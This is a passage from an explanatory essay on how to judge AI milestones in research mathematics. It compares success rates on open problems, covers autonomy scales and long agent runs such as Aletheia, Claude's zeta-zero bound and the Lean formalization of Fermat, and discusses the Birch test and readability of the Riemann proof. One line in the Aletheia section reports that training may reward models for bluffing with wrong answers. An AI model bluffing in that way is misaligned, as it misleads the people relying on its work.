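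The October release is still much more informative than OpenAI's August announcement, which gave no number of attempts. Its count of 4,000 largely fills the first of the five gaps. The count would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published the list before the run, because outsiders could then confirm that the company had counted every failure. The fifth gap remains because nobody outside OpenAI can run the model alongside its competitors.

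### Why 9% and 3% cannot be ranked

It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI's internal model, at 9%, was three times as good as GPT-6 Astra, at 3%. It may well have been better, but these two numbers don't show it. The rate for each run depends heavily on what counts:

| Run | What counts as solved | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | any correct answer | 13 of 700 | 1.9% |
| Aletheia | no earlier solution known | 4 of 700 | 0.6% |
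| GPT-6 Astra | Lean proof or disproof, one attempt, at most $300 | 2 of 68 | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Lean proof or disproof, any attempt or budget | 5 of 68 | 7.4% |
| OpenAI's internal model | any reported progress | 372 of about 4,000 | 9.3% |
| OpenAI's internal model | full solution claimed | about 234 of about 4,000 | 5.9% |

Changing only the definition of "solved" can reverse the ranking of OpenAI's model and Astra. FrontierMath Erdős counts only full solutions with Lean proofs. If OpenAI's full solutions are as likely as its other results to have a Lean proof, about 98 of the 234 (42%) would qualify. That is 2.5% of the 4,000 problems, slightly below Astra's 2.9%. If every complete Lean proof in the release belongs to a full solution, the rate is 3.9%. Neither figure is entirely fair to OpenAI's model, which did not have to write a Lean proof within $300.

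Even when two success rates use the same definitions, comparing them can still mislead if the lists differ in difficulty. Suppose that model A solves 10% of routine open problems and 1% of hard ones, while model B solves 12% and 3%. If A is tested on a list that is 90% routine and 10% hard, and B on a list of only hard problems, A scores 9.1% and B scores 3%. A then appears to be about three times as good, although B is better at both kinds of problem.

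OpenAI's figures suggest that the choice of problems can matter a lot. Leech and colleagues note that the company earlier announced a success rate of 45%. If that was for the same model, the problems or the rules for counting had probably changed, since the model is unlikely to have become five times worse. The rate on Bloom's list might also be higher than 9%, even though he chose the problems for their difficulty. For example, if OpenAI's release accounts for 10 of the 17 conjectures solved by late October, its rate on all 68 on the list is 15%.

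Success rates also depend on budget. The same model, Astra, settled two conjectures within the benchmark's limits and five when Epoch AI spent more. Continuing to fund promising attempts will usually solve more problems than stopping at $300.

Astra's two successes out of 68 are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If the conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. That range includes OpenAI's 9.3%, so chance alone could explain the difference.

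Adamczewski and Bloom report that an agent run by Tsoukalas and colleagues settled nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. That rate, 2.5%, is close to Astra's 2.9%, but Astra's two conjectures are much stronger evidence about significant mathematics because they came from a list that Bloom had selected for interest and difficulty. The 353 statements were whichever ones volunteers had already formalized in Lean, and they included variants and parts of problems. The nine that the agent settled came from seven problems, only four of which it unambiguously resolved.

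OpenAI could still make a fair comparison possible by letting Epoch AI run a copy of the October model, unchanged since before the release, on Bloom's 68 conjectures, with one attempt and a $300 budget per conjecture. Models trained since October may have the solutions in their training data, so ranking them would require a new list.

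## Research sustained without human direction

The success rates above are for problems that people had already stated, and FrontierMath Erdős gave a model at most 72 hours on each. Mathematicians often spend months on a project, and much of that time is spent deciding what to ask and what to try next. A more demanding milestone would require an AI system to choose or refine a question, work on it for the equivalent of months, recover from failed approaches and deliver a result, with no mathematical help from people.

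When a company calls a result autonomous, it may be making any of three claims:

- No help within a proof: a person states the problem, and the AI finds the whole argument.
- No help across a long project: the AI also decides which smaller results to aim for, when to abandon an approach and what to do instead, over what would be months of human work.
- No help in choosing the project: the AI decides which question is worth the effort.

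Finding a clever proof in an hour doesn't show that a model can sustain a longer project, and even a model that can work for weeks may need a person to tell it what to work on.

### How Aletheia produced a paper

Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia provided an early and unusually well documented case. It has three parts, each of which calls a Gemini model:

1. The Generator writes a candidate solution in ordinary mathematical language, not in Lean.
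2. The Verifier looks for errors in it.
3. The Reviser rewrites a flawed solution, and the Verifier checks the new version.
4. The cycle ends when the Verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit.

Feng and colleagues separated checking from writing because a model often detects errors in its finished answer that it missed while writing. They suggest two explanations. Training may reward bluffing, or a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Aletheia also often reports that it found no solution. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, but over 82% of those answers were correct.

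The paper concerns eigenweights, constants in arithmetic geometry, which applies geometry to questions about whole numbers. Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had studied a formula relating a kind of volume to derivatives of an L-function, a relative of the zeta function. The eigenweights determine which combination of derivatives the formula uses. The three mathematicians had calculated some of them but didn't know how to find them all.

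An earlier Google model had found one family of eigenweights whose values the three mathematicians already knew, and they liked its proof enough to replace their own. They then gave Aletheia the general question in three prompts, one each for symmetry groups of types A, C and D. Aletheia solved type A with methods from algebraic combinatorics that were unfamiliar to the mathematicians, then adapted them to types C and D. Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model and a similar amount of computing but lacked Aletheia's cycle, failed on all three prompts.

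Feng and colleagues describe the paper as generated without any human intervention. That is true of the mathematics, but a person wrote the final text because the researchers believe only people can take responsibility for a paper.

The case is good evidence that an AI can find a publishable proof without help, but weak evidence that it can sustain a long project. People noticed the question, knew that a special case had already been solved, and moved on to the next type after each success. The paper also came from a wider test on research problems, and the AI made no progress on its own on most of them.

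### Levels of autonomy and significance

The scales that Feng and colleagues use for autonomy and significance have these levels:

| Scale | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | H | Primarily human: people supply the core mathematics, and AI gives minor help |
| Autonomy | C | Collaboration: people and AI both contribute something essential |
| Autonomy | A | Essentially autonomous: AI supplies the core mathematics without essential human intervention |
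| Significance | 0 | Negligible novelty: suitable for a contest or a student exercise |
| Significance | 1 | Minor novelty: new, but below the standard of a professional paper |
| Significance | 2 | Publishable in a reputable research journal |
| Significance | 3 | Major advance: worthy of one of the top five general journals |
| Significance | 4 | Landmark breakthrough, of the kind seen once in a generation |

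The eigenweights paper is A2 in this scheme. In March 2026 Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to level 3. Several results later that year reached it, although their autonomy is harder to grade:

- The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is probably A3. Gowers's verdict supports the 3. The A rests on the word of Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, who said that a general-purpose model found the solution without human input, as Johnson (2026) reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.
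- The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is C3 or A3. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem to Alpöge, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. People may pose the question for a level A result, so the suggestion doesn't lower the grade, but any guidance Alpöge gave Claude during the search might.
- The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is C4, because Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied essential ideas.

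These levels do not record how long the work took or who chose the question. A one-hour proof and a six-month research program could both receive an A, so an A shows only that no human helped with the proof itself.

### Two views of what is missing

In his interview with Epoch AI early in 2026, Litt argued that models could not do high-quality research alone mainly because they could not complete long tasks, and that the same limit kept them from automating other work. "No task that takes a human six months can the models do," he said. He expected them to produce good mathematics once they could handle software projects of that length.

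His argument draws on his own experience. He rarely solves a problem with one brilliant idea, and when a solution does come to him suddenly, he has usually been thinking about the problem for months. A new technique may be a hundred familiar things put together, and putting them together takes time. Litt was unsure whether time was all that was needed.

Bubeck sees a different weakness. He told Johnson that when he works on a problem, it belongs to a broader program, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas." Lauren Williams of First Proof made a similar point about questions, saying that a geologist could ask for the average color of a rock on Earth, which would be a real question but probably not an interesting one.

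If Litt is right, models will become better researchers more or less automatically as they become able to work for longer, whereas Bubeck's view implies that a model could work for a year without stopping and still need a person to give the work a purpose.

### What long runs have achieved

In August 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts, tested ideas against known zeros of the zeta function and refereed one another's work.

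Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line where all of them would lie if the hypothesis were true. The previous record was 41.6%. Claude's result answered a different question from the one Sumner had set. Even a figure of 100% would leave the hypothesis open, as Scientific American explains, because a tiny subset of the infinitely many zeros could still be exceptions. Before writing up the result, Claude had subagents search for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and check 54 papers to see whether it was already known.

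Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself." They contained no mathematics, but Anthropic thinks they helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. A mathematician working alone would have to decide whether to continue after 650 failures, but Sumner made that decision for Claude, so the run doesn't fully show that Claude could have sustained the project by itself.

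Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents spent eleven days in August turning the existing proof of that theorem into Lean code. The final theorem depends on 29,511 other theorems. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics or Lean, though they sometimes commented on priorities.

The log records many small failures and recoveries. On day 3 one agent pointed out that another had wrongly assumed a limit on the denominators of certain series. The second agent checked, agreed and dropped its planned route. On day 4 an agent found that a lemma listed as a few days' work depended on Ribet's theorem, which the project's plan estimated would take months. Estimates could also be far too high. On the morning of day 5 the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the remaining work on a theorem by Barry Mazur, but the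 agents finished it that evening.

This is strong evidence that AI can keep a large project coherent. It is weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries, because Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had found the overall strategy in the 1990s. The agents could abandon one way of proving a lemma without having to reconsider that strategy.

They also had Lean to reject invalid steps. Some other systems rely on an AI critic instead. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in rounds. One or more models try to prove the result, another criticizes their work and updates the shared notes, and a third writes a summary for the next round. If the critic accepts a false lemma, later agents may repeat it "with increasing confidence."

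Zámečník and colleagues ran the system on about 3,800 open problems from research papers, without guidance on any particular problem. They estimate, partly from AI assessments, that it solved 214 of them, or 5.6%. Each run lasted only two or four rounds, so the runs test unaided proof on a large scale but provide little evidence about perseverance.

The harness Ansatz, which Jiang and colleagues built for longer investigations, records every claim and what it depends on. If a verifier approved a claim by mistake, withdrawing the claim also removes the results that rely on it. Failed approaches stay in the record with the evidence against them, so a new session can avoid repeating them. The record limits the damage from an error only after a person or a program has found the error.

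In other projects, people still do part of this work. *Iteris* (2026) reports long exploratory runs on two open problems in computational mathematics, after which people verified the drafts, repaired the mathematics where necessary and reorganized the text. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) reports ten solved problems over a two-month deployment of a system designed to take human feedback, but this does not mean that any single project lasted two months.

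The runs support a narrower version of Litt's view. The length of a task alone no longer stops AI when it has a known approach and a reliable way to check each step. But none of these runs shows an AI doing months' worth of original research without anyone to prompt it, correct it or tell it to continue.

### Choosing the question

Some systems now pick their own problems. In the autonomous mode of *Infinity Machine* (2026), a person supplies only a general goal. An agent called the scout searches catalogues of open problems, picks one and checks that it is still open. The system uses cases with known outcomes to test the program that will judge solutions. A fresh agent then tries to get invalid solutions past that program, because a system that writes its own judging program could easily make a mistake in it. No person needs to intervene before the final report.

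By default, the scout looks only for problems whose best known answer is an explicit object or number that a computer can check. Beating a published record on such a problem can be a real contribution. But the scout chooses from questions people have already asked, and its criteria exclude most of the questions that start a new line of research.

Claude's result on the zeta function is better evidence that an AI can usefully change its question, because Claude found something worth proving while failing at its assigned task. Feng and colleagues describe a less impressive example. After Aletheia solved one of Erdős's problems, mathematicians asked Gemini Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization." It proposed one with a heuristic argument but no rigorous proof. People then generalized the theorem further, proved their version and found examples showing that it was the best possible.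 The AI contributed to the direction of the work, but people decided that the problem was worth generalizing.

### Comparing 27 hours with six months

The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

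Twenty-seven hours is less than four working days. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, or 39 times as long. At the reported pace, models would reach six months after a little over five doublings, around the middle of 2028, and would still fail half the time at tasks of that length.

This extrapolation probably overstates AI's abilities. The tasks mostly involve software, while mathematical research involves decisions that no program can grade. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when work is scored as a whole rather than by automatic tests. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations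 useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from their own research. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If a similar gap applied to mathematics, closing it would take another year and a half at the pace METR measures, and Naam finds that AI's performance on real work is improving more slowly than that.

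Yet the time a problem takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, as First Proof's June batch showed. That time includes every failed approach, and a model may avoid them all if it has learned the right technique. Litt told Epoch AI that he doesn't much like the measure himself. A professional might take longer than a well-trained student to solve an Olympiad problem without being a worse mathematician.

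An AI's running time is no better a measure of sustained research, because many agents can work in parallel. Sixty subagents running for a day and a half could work a total of up to 2,160 hours, about as many as a person works in a year, and OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations used 10,000 agents. A milestone would therefore be better if it specified the structure of the work. It could require a result that depends on a long series of intermediate discoveries, with at least one major change of strategy that the AI made by itself.

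### Measuring human steering

The easiest way to assess human help is to read everything people told the AI. *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, says it is critical that mathematicians know the details of the new tools and how people are using them. Feng and colleagues suggest that each paper come with a "human-AI interaction card", a short table of who contributed what, in order, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs.

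Their card for a paper on independent sets by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo shows that Aletheia supplied the strategy, a role one might have expected people to play. Lee and Seo posed a difficult extension of their theorem, and Aletheia replied with an outline that contained the crucial ideas. The two mathematicians then worked out the details and found simpler proofs.

The amount that developers disclosed about human help in the results of 2026 varies widely:

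| Result | What the developer or mathematician published |
|---|---|
| Eigenweights paper | All prompts and raw outputs |
| Bound on the zeros of the zeta function | Detailed transcripts |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | A summary of what people did, with excerpts mostly chosen by Claude |
| OpenAI's October release | Prompts and summaries of reasoning for ten results |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge's own account, with a timeline |

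A transcript shows what people said to the model but not how much it helped. An expert may give a hint that the model would soon have found on its own, or ask a seemingly neutral question that steers it away from many wrong approaches.

Fixing the prompts in advance removes some of this doubt. For First Proof's February batch, Feng and colleagues pasted in each problem unchanged and used a prompt written beforehand to filter and format the answers. They ran two versions of Aletheia. The experts they consulted accepted, by majority verdict, at least one answer to six of the ten problems. Nobody could steer the system during a run, but counting the better of two answers gives a higher score than a single attempt would.

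The most informative test would be to repeat a successful project with and without the expert's help. Researchers would run the same version of the model many times from the same starting point, giving it the original problem every time but the expert's mathematical suggestions in only some of the runs. They would cut off its web access so that it couldn't look up the published answer. If the model succeeded in 12 of 20 runs with the suggestions and 2 of 20 without them, the expert's help would clearly have been important.

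Feng and colleagues came closest to this when they gave their prompts to Deep Think, but they were testing the value of Aletheia's design rather than the value of the people's contribution. They found the conversation behind the paper that generalized the Erdős problem too messy to repeat exactly. The same difficulty would arise with the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude for weeks and presumably responded to what Claude produced.

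Sumner's conversation would be much easier to repeat, because a short script could replace him by sending "keep going" whenever Claude stopped. If Claude still reached the 67.2% bound in a fair share of runs, that would show that any harness could supply the encouragement, and the case for calling the result autonomous would be stronger.

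## New concepts and understanding as the test

An AI that proved famous theorems without being prompted to continue would still not satisfy every mathematician. Some think the hardest part of their work is inventing the concepts that make a problem manageable, and others think a proof matters mainly for what people learn from it. A test based on understanding, unlike one based on new concepts, also depends on the mathematicians, since an AI could write a brilliant proof that nobody has yet had time to absorb.

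### What counts as a new concept

Early in 2026 a high school student asked Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist and First Proof organizer, whether AI would make mathematicians useless. Hairer replied that mathematics was fairly safe. He said models had become good at made-up problems, but he had seen no plausible example of one coming up with "a genuinely new idea and/or concept," according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, a reprinted New York Times interview.

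Hairer was describing what he had seen rather than setting a formal test, and his "and/or" covers two very different achievements. An idea can be a new use for familiar tools, while a concept is a new kind of object to think about, such as the group, which lets mathematicians study symmetry in general. If one good idea is enough, AI probably passed in May, when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The disproof used methods from algebraic number theory that, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* points out, specialists in such problems did not usually use. If a new concept is required, it is hard to name a result from 2026 that clearly qualifies.

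The work of David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, illustrates why concepts might deserve more credit than theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) ranks Theorem 0.5 of one of his old algebra preprints as his second-best result. Its proof takes only a few pages once the definitions are in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework that made it easy to express. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but a 700-page book uses its language. He also used one of its definitions to solve a classical problem, and that solution made his reputation. Bessis calls the version of himself who solved the problem "a social parasite" of the version who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician.

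He blames an unwritten scoring system in which definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. On this view, AI could wreck careers that depend on proving theorems while barely affecting the most valuable part of mathematics.

But his own story also shows why mathematicians came to rely on theorems. Outsiders could tell his definition was good because it helped solve a problem they already cared about. Otherwise, they would have had little more than his word. So a theorem may be the best available evidence of a concept's value, even if it measures that value poorly.

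Emily Riehl, the critic of the Olympiad tests quoted above, has tried to turn these intuitions into something testable. Riehl, in *Testing Artificial Mathematical Intelligence*, a set of slides that was online by December 2025, proposes 19 tests and names the judges for each. They start with tasks such as running algebra software correctly. The most demanding three are:

- Original proof: the AI writes a new proof both in code and in ordinary language. In the harder version, the proof settles an interesting open conjecture.
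- Original theorem: the AI also chooses what to prove.
- Original definition: the AI invents a definition, formalizes examples of it, and proves theorems at the same level of generality. In the harder version, the definition is an interesting conceptual advance with non-trivial applications.

The judges for all three are the proof assistant, the people who maintain its library, and a journal's referees and editors.

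The definition test comes closest to what Hairer and Bessis care about. It sensibly requires theorems and examples along with the definition, but an uninteresting definition can have both. For example, one could call a number "speckled" if its digits add up to a multiple of 7. Then 7, 25 and 16,000 are speckled, and there are infinitely many speckled numbers because one can keep adding zeros to the end of 7. Lean would accept all of this, but mathematicians would not find it interesting. The test therefore relies on the referees' taste to decide what is interesting, and people are likely to disagree about that.

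### The Birch test

To pass the Birch test, an AI must propose a conjecture that others want to prove. The test is named after Bryan Birch, who plotted computer data about certain equations with Peter Swinnerton-Dyer in the early 1960s. This led them to a conjecture that later became a Millennium Prize problem. In autumn 2023, a group of mathematicians, physicists and AI researchers in Cambridge half-jokingly proposed the test after watching a recorded lecture by Birch. Two of them, Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences and his colleague Mikhail Burtsev, described it in Nature in early 2024.

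In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He gives the three conditions for a discovery:

- Automatic: the AI generates it "without humans mucking about in the process."
- Interpretable: it is concrete enough for someone to state it as a conjecture.
- Non-trivial: it is hard and interesting enough for the mathematical community to work on. "Most importantly," it must make Birch happy.

The second condition rules out work like his own first experiment. In 2017 he trained a neural network to predict certain numbers that describe geometric shapes, and it soon got more than 90% of them right. But he could not extract a theorem or an idea from the network, and he now says that "an oracle is not mathematics."

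The closest anyone has come is a pattern called murmurations, which he found with three colleagues. It concerns equations such as y² = x³ − x. If only remainders on division by 5 matter, this equation has 7 solutions, 2 more than the expected average of 5. Mathematicians can average such differences, prime by prime, over many equations of the same rank, a measure of how plentiful an equation's solutions in fractions are. On a graph, the averages rise and fall like a flock of starlings. The discovery was non-trivial, since number theorists are still working on the conjecture it suggested, but it wasn't automatic because the discoverers had guided the AI.

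The third condition becomes harder to meet as AI gets better at proofs. DeepMind researchers used AI to find new relations among quantities that describe knots, but Yang-Hui He judges that this discovery fails the condition because it was easy enough for the researchers to prove themselves. An AI that raised a deep conjecture and immediately proved it might fail for the same reason, since it would leave the community nothing to work on. It would be fairer to judge a conjecture by its significance than by whether it stays open.

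*Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that, as of 2026, no major conjecture raised by AI has passed the test. It also says that the big results of that summer look automatic, interpretable and "hardly trivial," although Birch has yet to give his opinion. Both can be true only if the test covers answers as well as conjectures. The stricter reading, which counts only conjectures, seems better. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture answered questions that people had asked decades earlier, and Yang-Hui He himself says that creating new problems, conjectures and fields is in a way the heart of the test. He is neutral on whether AI can do that. Some of his colleagues think it never will, but he points out that solving open problems already takes creativity.

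### First proofs and right proofs

Terence Tao's essay is about what happens to a proof after somebody finds it. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible, then adds a requirement whenever he notices a way to meet the goal without helping mathematics. Somebody must verify the solutions, since many would be wrong, and explain the verified proofs, since they might baffle everyone. Tao writes that a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" at the last stage, when mathematicians slowly absorb it into the standard theory.

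A small example shows the difference between checking a result and understanding it. The sum of the first n odd numbers is always n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof is a line of algebra. If the sum so far is n², adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². This is correct, and a computer can check it. Another proof uses dots. Start with one dot, place 3 more around two of its sides to make a 2 × 2 square, then 5 more to make a 3 × 3 square, and so on. The picture makes it obvious why squares appear, and it suggests building up a cube in layers the same way, which gives 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64, or 4³.

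For Tao, the right proof gives a neat picture, states the result in its natural generality, and connects it to neighboring results, so that others can teach and use it. The search for such a proof has already begun for one AI result, OpenAI's unit distance theorem, for which Will Sawin found a better proof.

In the past, mathematicians could reasonably reward whoever proved a theorem first. Solving a hard problem usually also produced new techniques, students who learned them, and eventually textbooks, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of that broader progress. Tao expects this to change as AI produces proofs faster than people can check, explain or absorb them. He therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and the slow work of putting results into definitive form. His rule of thumb is that authors should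 not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even if it has passed a formal check.

Better writing by the AI would not fully solve the problem. First Proof's reviewers found that exposition lagged behind correctness, but Tao thinks a proof can also be too polished. Human authors leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. If an AI makes the hard steps read as smoothly as the routine ones, readers can get through the proof easily without learning much from it.

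*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that Tao's stages begin only once somebody has a claim to prove. It gives the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which went through all the usual stages and into the curriculum. None of those stages includes the step that made Turing's paper possible, when he noticed that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could become a mathematical object. The objection is fair, though Tao says that building theories needs a separate analysis.

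### Reading the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an unusually clear example of a proof that establishes a theorem without explaining it. Several independent programs have checked Levent Alpöge's Lean code, so mathematicians know that the theorem is true. But Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true."

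Alpöge first said he had not released a version in ordinary language because it ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he said this number was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge also admitted deliberately making the Lean version long, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and he bets that most of it is unnecessary. The proof's size is therefore poor evidence that AI can only write unreadable proofs.

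AI proofs may also be hard to read because they tend to build arguments from basic tools where a person would cite a later, more established theorem. An expert may have to work through many pages before recognizing a familiar result. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports this tendency after comparing which earlier results AI and human proofs cite. Different AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled the human proofs.

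People began shortening and explaining the Riemann proof within days, mostly with AI doing the drafting. McBurnett lists what they had produced by November 30:

| Version | Led by | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | Levent Alpöge, Anthropic | 17 million lines |
| Shortened Lean proof | Luke Sernau and colleagues, Anthropic | about 300,000 lines |
| Exposition | Michael Rubinstein, University of Waterloo | 265 pages |
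| Outline of the shortened proof | Michael Rubinstein | 45 pages |
| Readable account | Jimmie Adriazola, Arizona State University | 73 pages |

Sernau's team cut about 98% of the code in ten days or less, which supports Alpöge's guess. On December 1 the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians, according to Plus' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. This is quick progress for such an important result, but a 45-page outline can be easy to follow and still leave the reader unsure why the theorem holds. Adriazola's account lists steps still taken on trust.

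The proof has a mixed record on the criteria above. It fails the Birch test, because Riemann posed the conjecture and Alpöge chose the approach. It has a better chance of meeting Hairer's criterion. Claude's proposal to use a chain of √X theta lifts looks like a new idea, and the company Axiom extended the method to a wider family of number systems within ten days, although that extension depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized as part of it. Riehl would not have counted the original release as a proof, because she requires human referees to have vetted both the code and an accompanying text in ordinary language. The new expositions could serve as that text.

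Tao's final stage is years away. Alpöge seems to agree that the field needs better concepts, since he thinks any real difficulty in the proof shows that "our setup is just dumb at the moment."

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go much further than Tao. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof is special because a reader can in principle go through it and see that the theorem is true, without trusting anyone. An unintelligible proof gives no such insight. The loss is real, but "empty" is too strong. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". Those conclusions are now theorems, even if no one understands why the hypothesis holds.

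Readability also doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a rival proof, 940 pages long and written entirely by humans. About ninety people and their coding agents formalized it and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

### Whether the goalposts moved

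Suspiciously, talk of concepts and understanding became prominent just as AI began proving famous theorems. Computer scientists have an adage, usually credited to Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever has not been done yet. Yang-Hui He remarks that this definition was comfortable for decades because it guaranteed that AI never arrived. A mathematician who decides after each AI success that real mathematics must be something else is defining mathematics in the same way.

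The simplest reply is that several of the criteria are older than the results they supposedly dismiss:

| Criterion | When its author stated it | First major AI result afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Birch test | Autumn 2023 | Olympiad silver medal, 2024 |
| Riehl's tests | By December 2025 | Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 |
| Hairer's new idea or concept | Early 2026 | Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 |
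| Bessis on theorems | April 2026 | Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 |
| Tao on digesting proofs | July 2026 lecture, August essay | OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 |

Yang-Hui He's *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024) already applied the Birch test's conditions strictly and concluded that no discovery had met all three. If anything, his wording has since become more lenient toward AI. His 2026 ban on "mucking about" is looser than his rule in *Mathematics* (2025), which forbade people to choose the data, the literature or the algorithm.

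Tao and the two philosophers are easier to criticize on timing, because Tao gave his lecture after the unit distance result and the philosophers wrote after the Riemann proof. The introduction to their article even advertises "a radical new definition" of proof. But the value they defend is much older. In 1994 the Fields medalist William Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people understand and think more clearly about mathematics. He thought the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem came from people's desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about its correctness.

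The dates are not a complete defense of the critics, because a criterion can be old and still have had little influence until AI met the others. If a person had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2020 with a correct but ugly argument, mathematicians would surely have celebrated, even if they later complained about the exposition. Bessis's description of who gets the best jobs suggests as much. A profession that rewarded people for theorems and now says theorems aren't the point when AI proves them has changed its standard, even if Thurston had wanted it to change decades earlier.

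Tao can answer this better than most, because he wants to change the standard for humans too. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI can do a reasonable share of research tasks, and asks what mathematicians should value if so. His essay is therefore not evidence that AI has not done research mathematics. The Birch test and Riehl's definition test support that argument better, because each describes something an AI could do but, on the evidence so far, has not clearly done.

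### Scoring concepts and understanding

Lauren Williams of First Proof admits that a model's performance would be much harder to evaluate if her team asked it for a big question or a framework instead of a proof. Two people can agree on every fact about a theorem and still disagree about whether the idea behind it is "genuinely new," so they would need a judge to settle a bet based on Hairer's remark.

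Two of the Birch test's conditions are easier to check. Complete logs would show how much people intervened, and anyone could see whether the AI had produced a precise statement. Non-triviality is harder to judge. In *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, Das (2026) tries to measure it with a program that converts each conjecture into a list of coordinates, then calculates how far a new conjecture lies from a group of selected known ones, in units that reflect the group's spread. With a single coordinate, if the known conjectures average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a new one at 16 is at distance 3.

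Two people who disagree would at least get the same score. But someone has to choose which known conjectures to use, and a statement can be unusual without being interesting, as the speckled numbers might be. Das also suggests using the measure to find errors in new statements, so an unusual score could as easily indicate a mistake as a valuable idea.

How other mathematicians use a concept would be more convincing evidence. Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof says that mathematicians tend to judge a solved problem by the questions it raises, and can be disappointed by an answer that closes off a subject. Two opponents could agree that an AI's definition counts if, within three years, five papers by people with no tie to the developer use it to prove results that can be stated without it. Bessis's definition passed a similar test when it helped to solve a classical problem, but "speckled" would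 never pass. The test is slow, and a determined company could encourage people to write the papers. To guard against that, the opponents would also want a journal of agreed quality to have accepted them.

Understanding is easier to score than it sounds if researchers test readers instead of asking how enlightened they feel. For the Riemann proof, they could take Rubinstein's 45-page outline, make five of its steps false, and give it to number theorists who have not seen the original. They could also ask which parts of the argument would still hold if the zeta function were replaced by a similar function for which the hypothesis fails. Readers who understand why the theorem is true should be able to find most of the false steps and say where the argument fails for the other function, which readers who have only learned to follow the prose probably could not do. People could agree on this test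 even if some consider the proof an empty triumph and others consider it the greatest theorem of the century.

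## Contamination and disputes over credit

A reader can understand a proof perfectly without knowing where its ideas came from. For a milestone the origin matters, because an AI that repeats a published argument has not done research. In the lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom drew on, Tao warned that some or all of an AI's solution may already be in print. Contamination is therefore a matter of degree, and a student's homework can illustrate the main levels:

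- The full solution is available. A student who has read the proof that √2 is not a fraction, and writes it out again, has shown a good memory.
- A close relative is available. The same student can prove that √3 is not a fraction by replacing "even" with "divisible by 3" throughout.
- Only the techniques are available. To show that √2 + √3 is not a fraction, the student can square it, which gives 5 + 2√6. If the sum were a fraction, √6 would be one too, and the familiar method rules that out. The student had to think of squaring.

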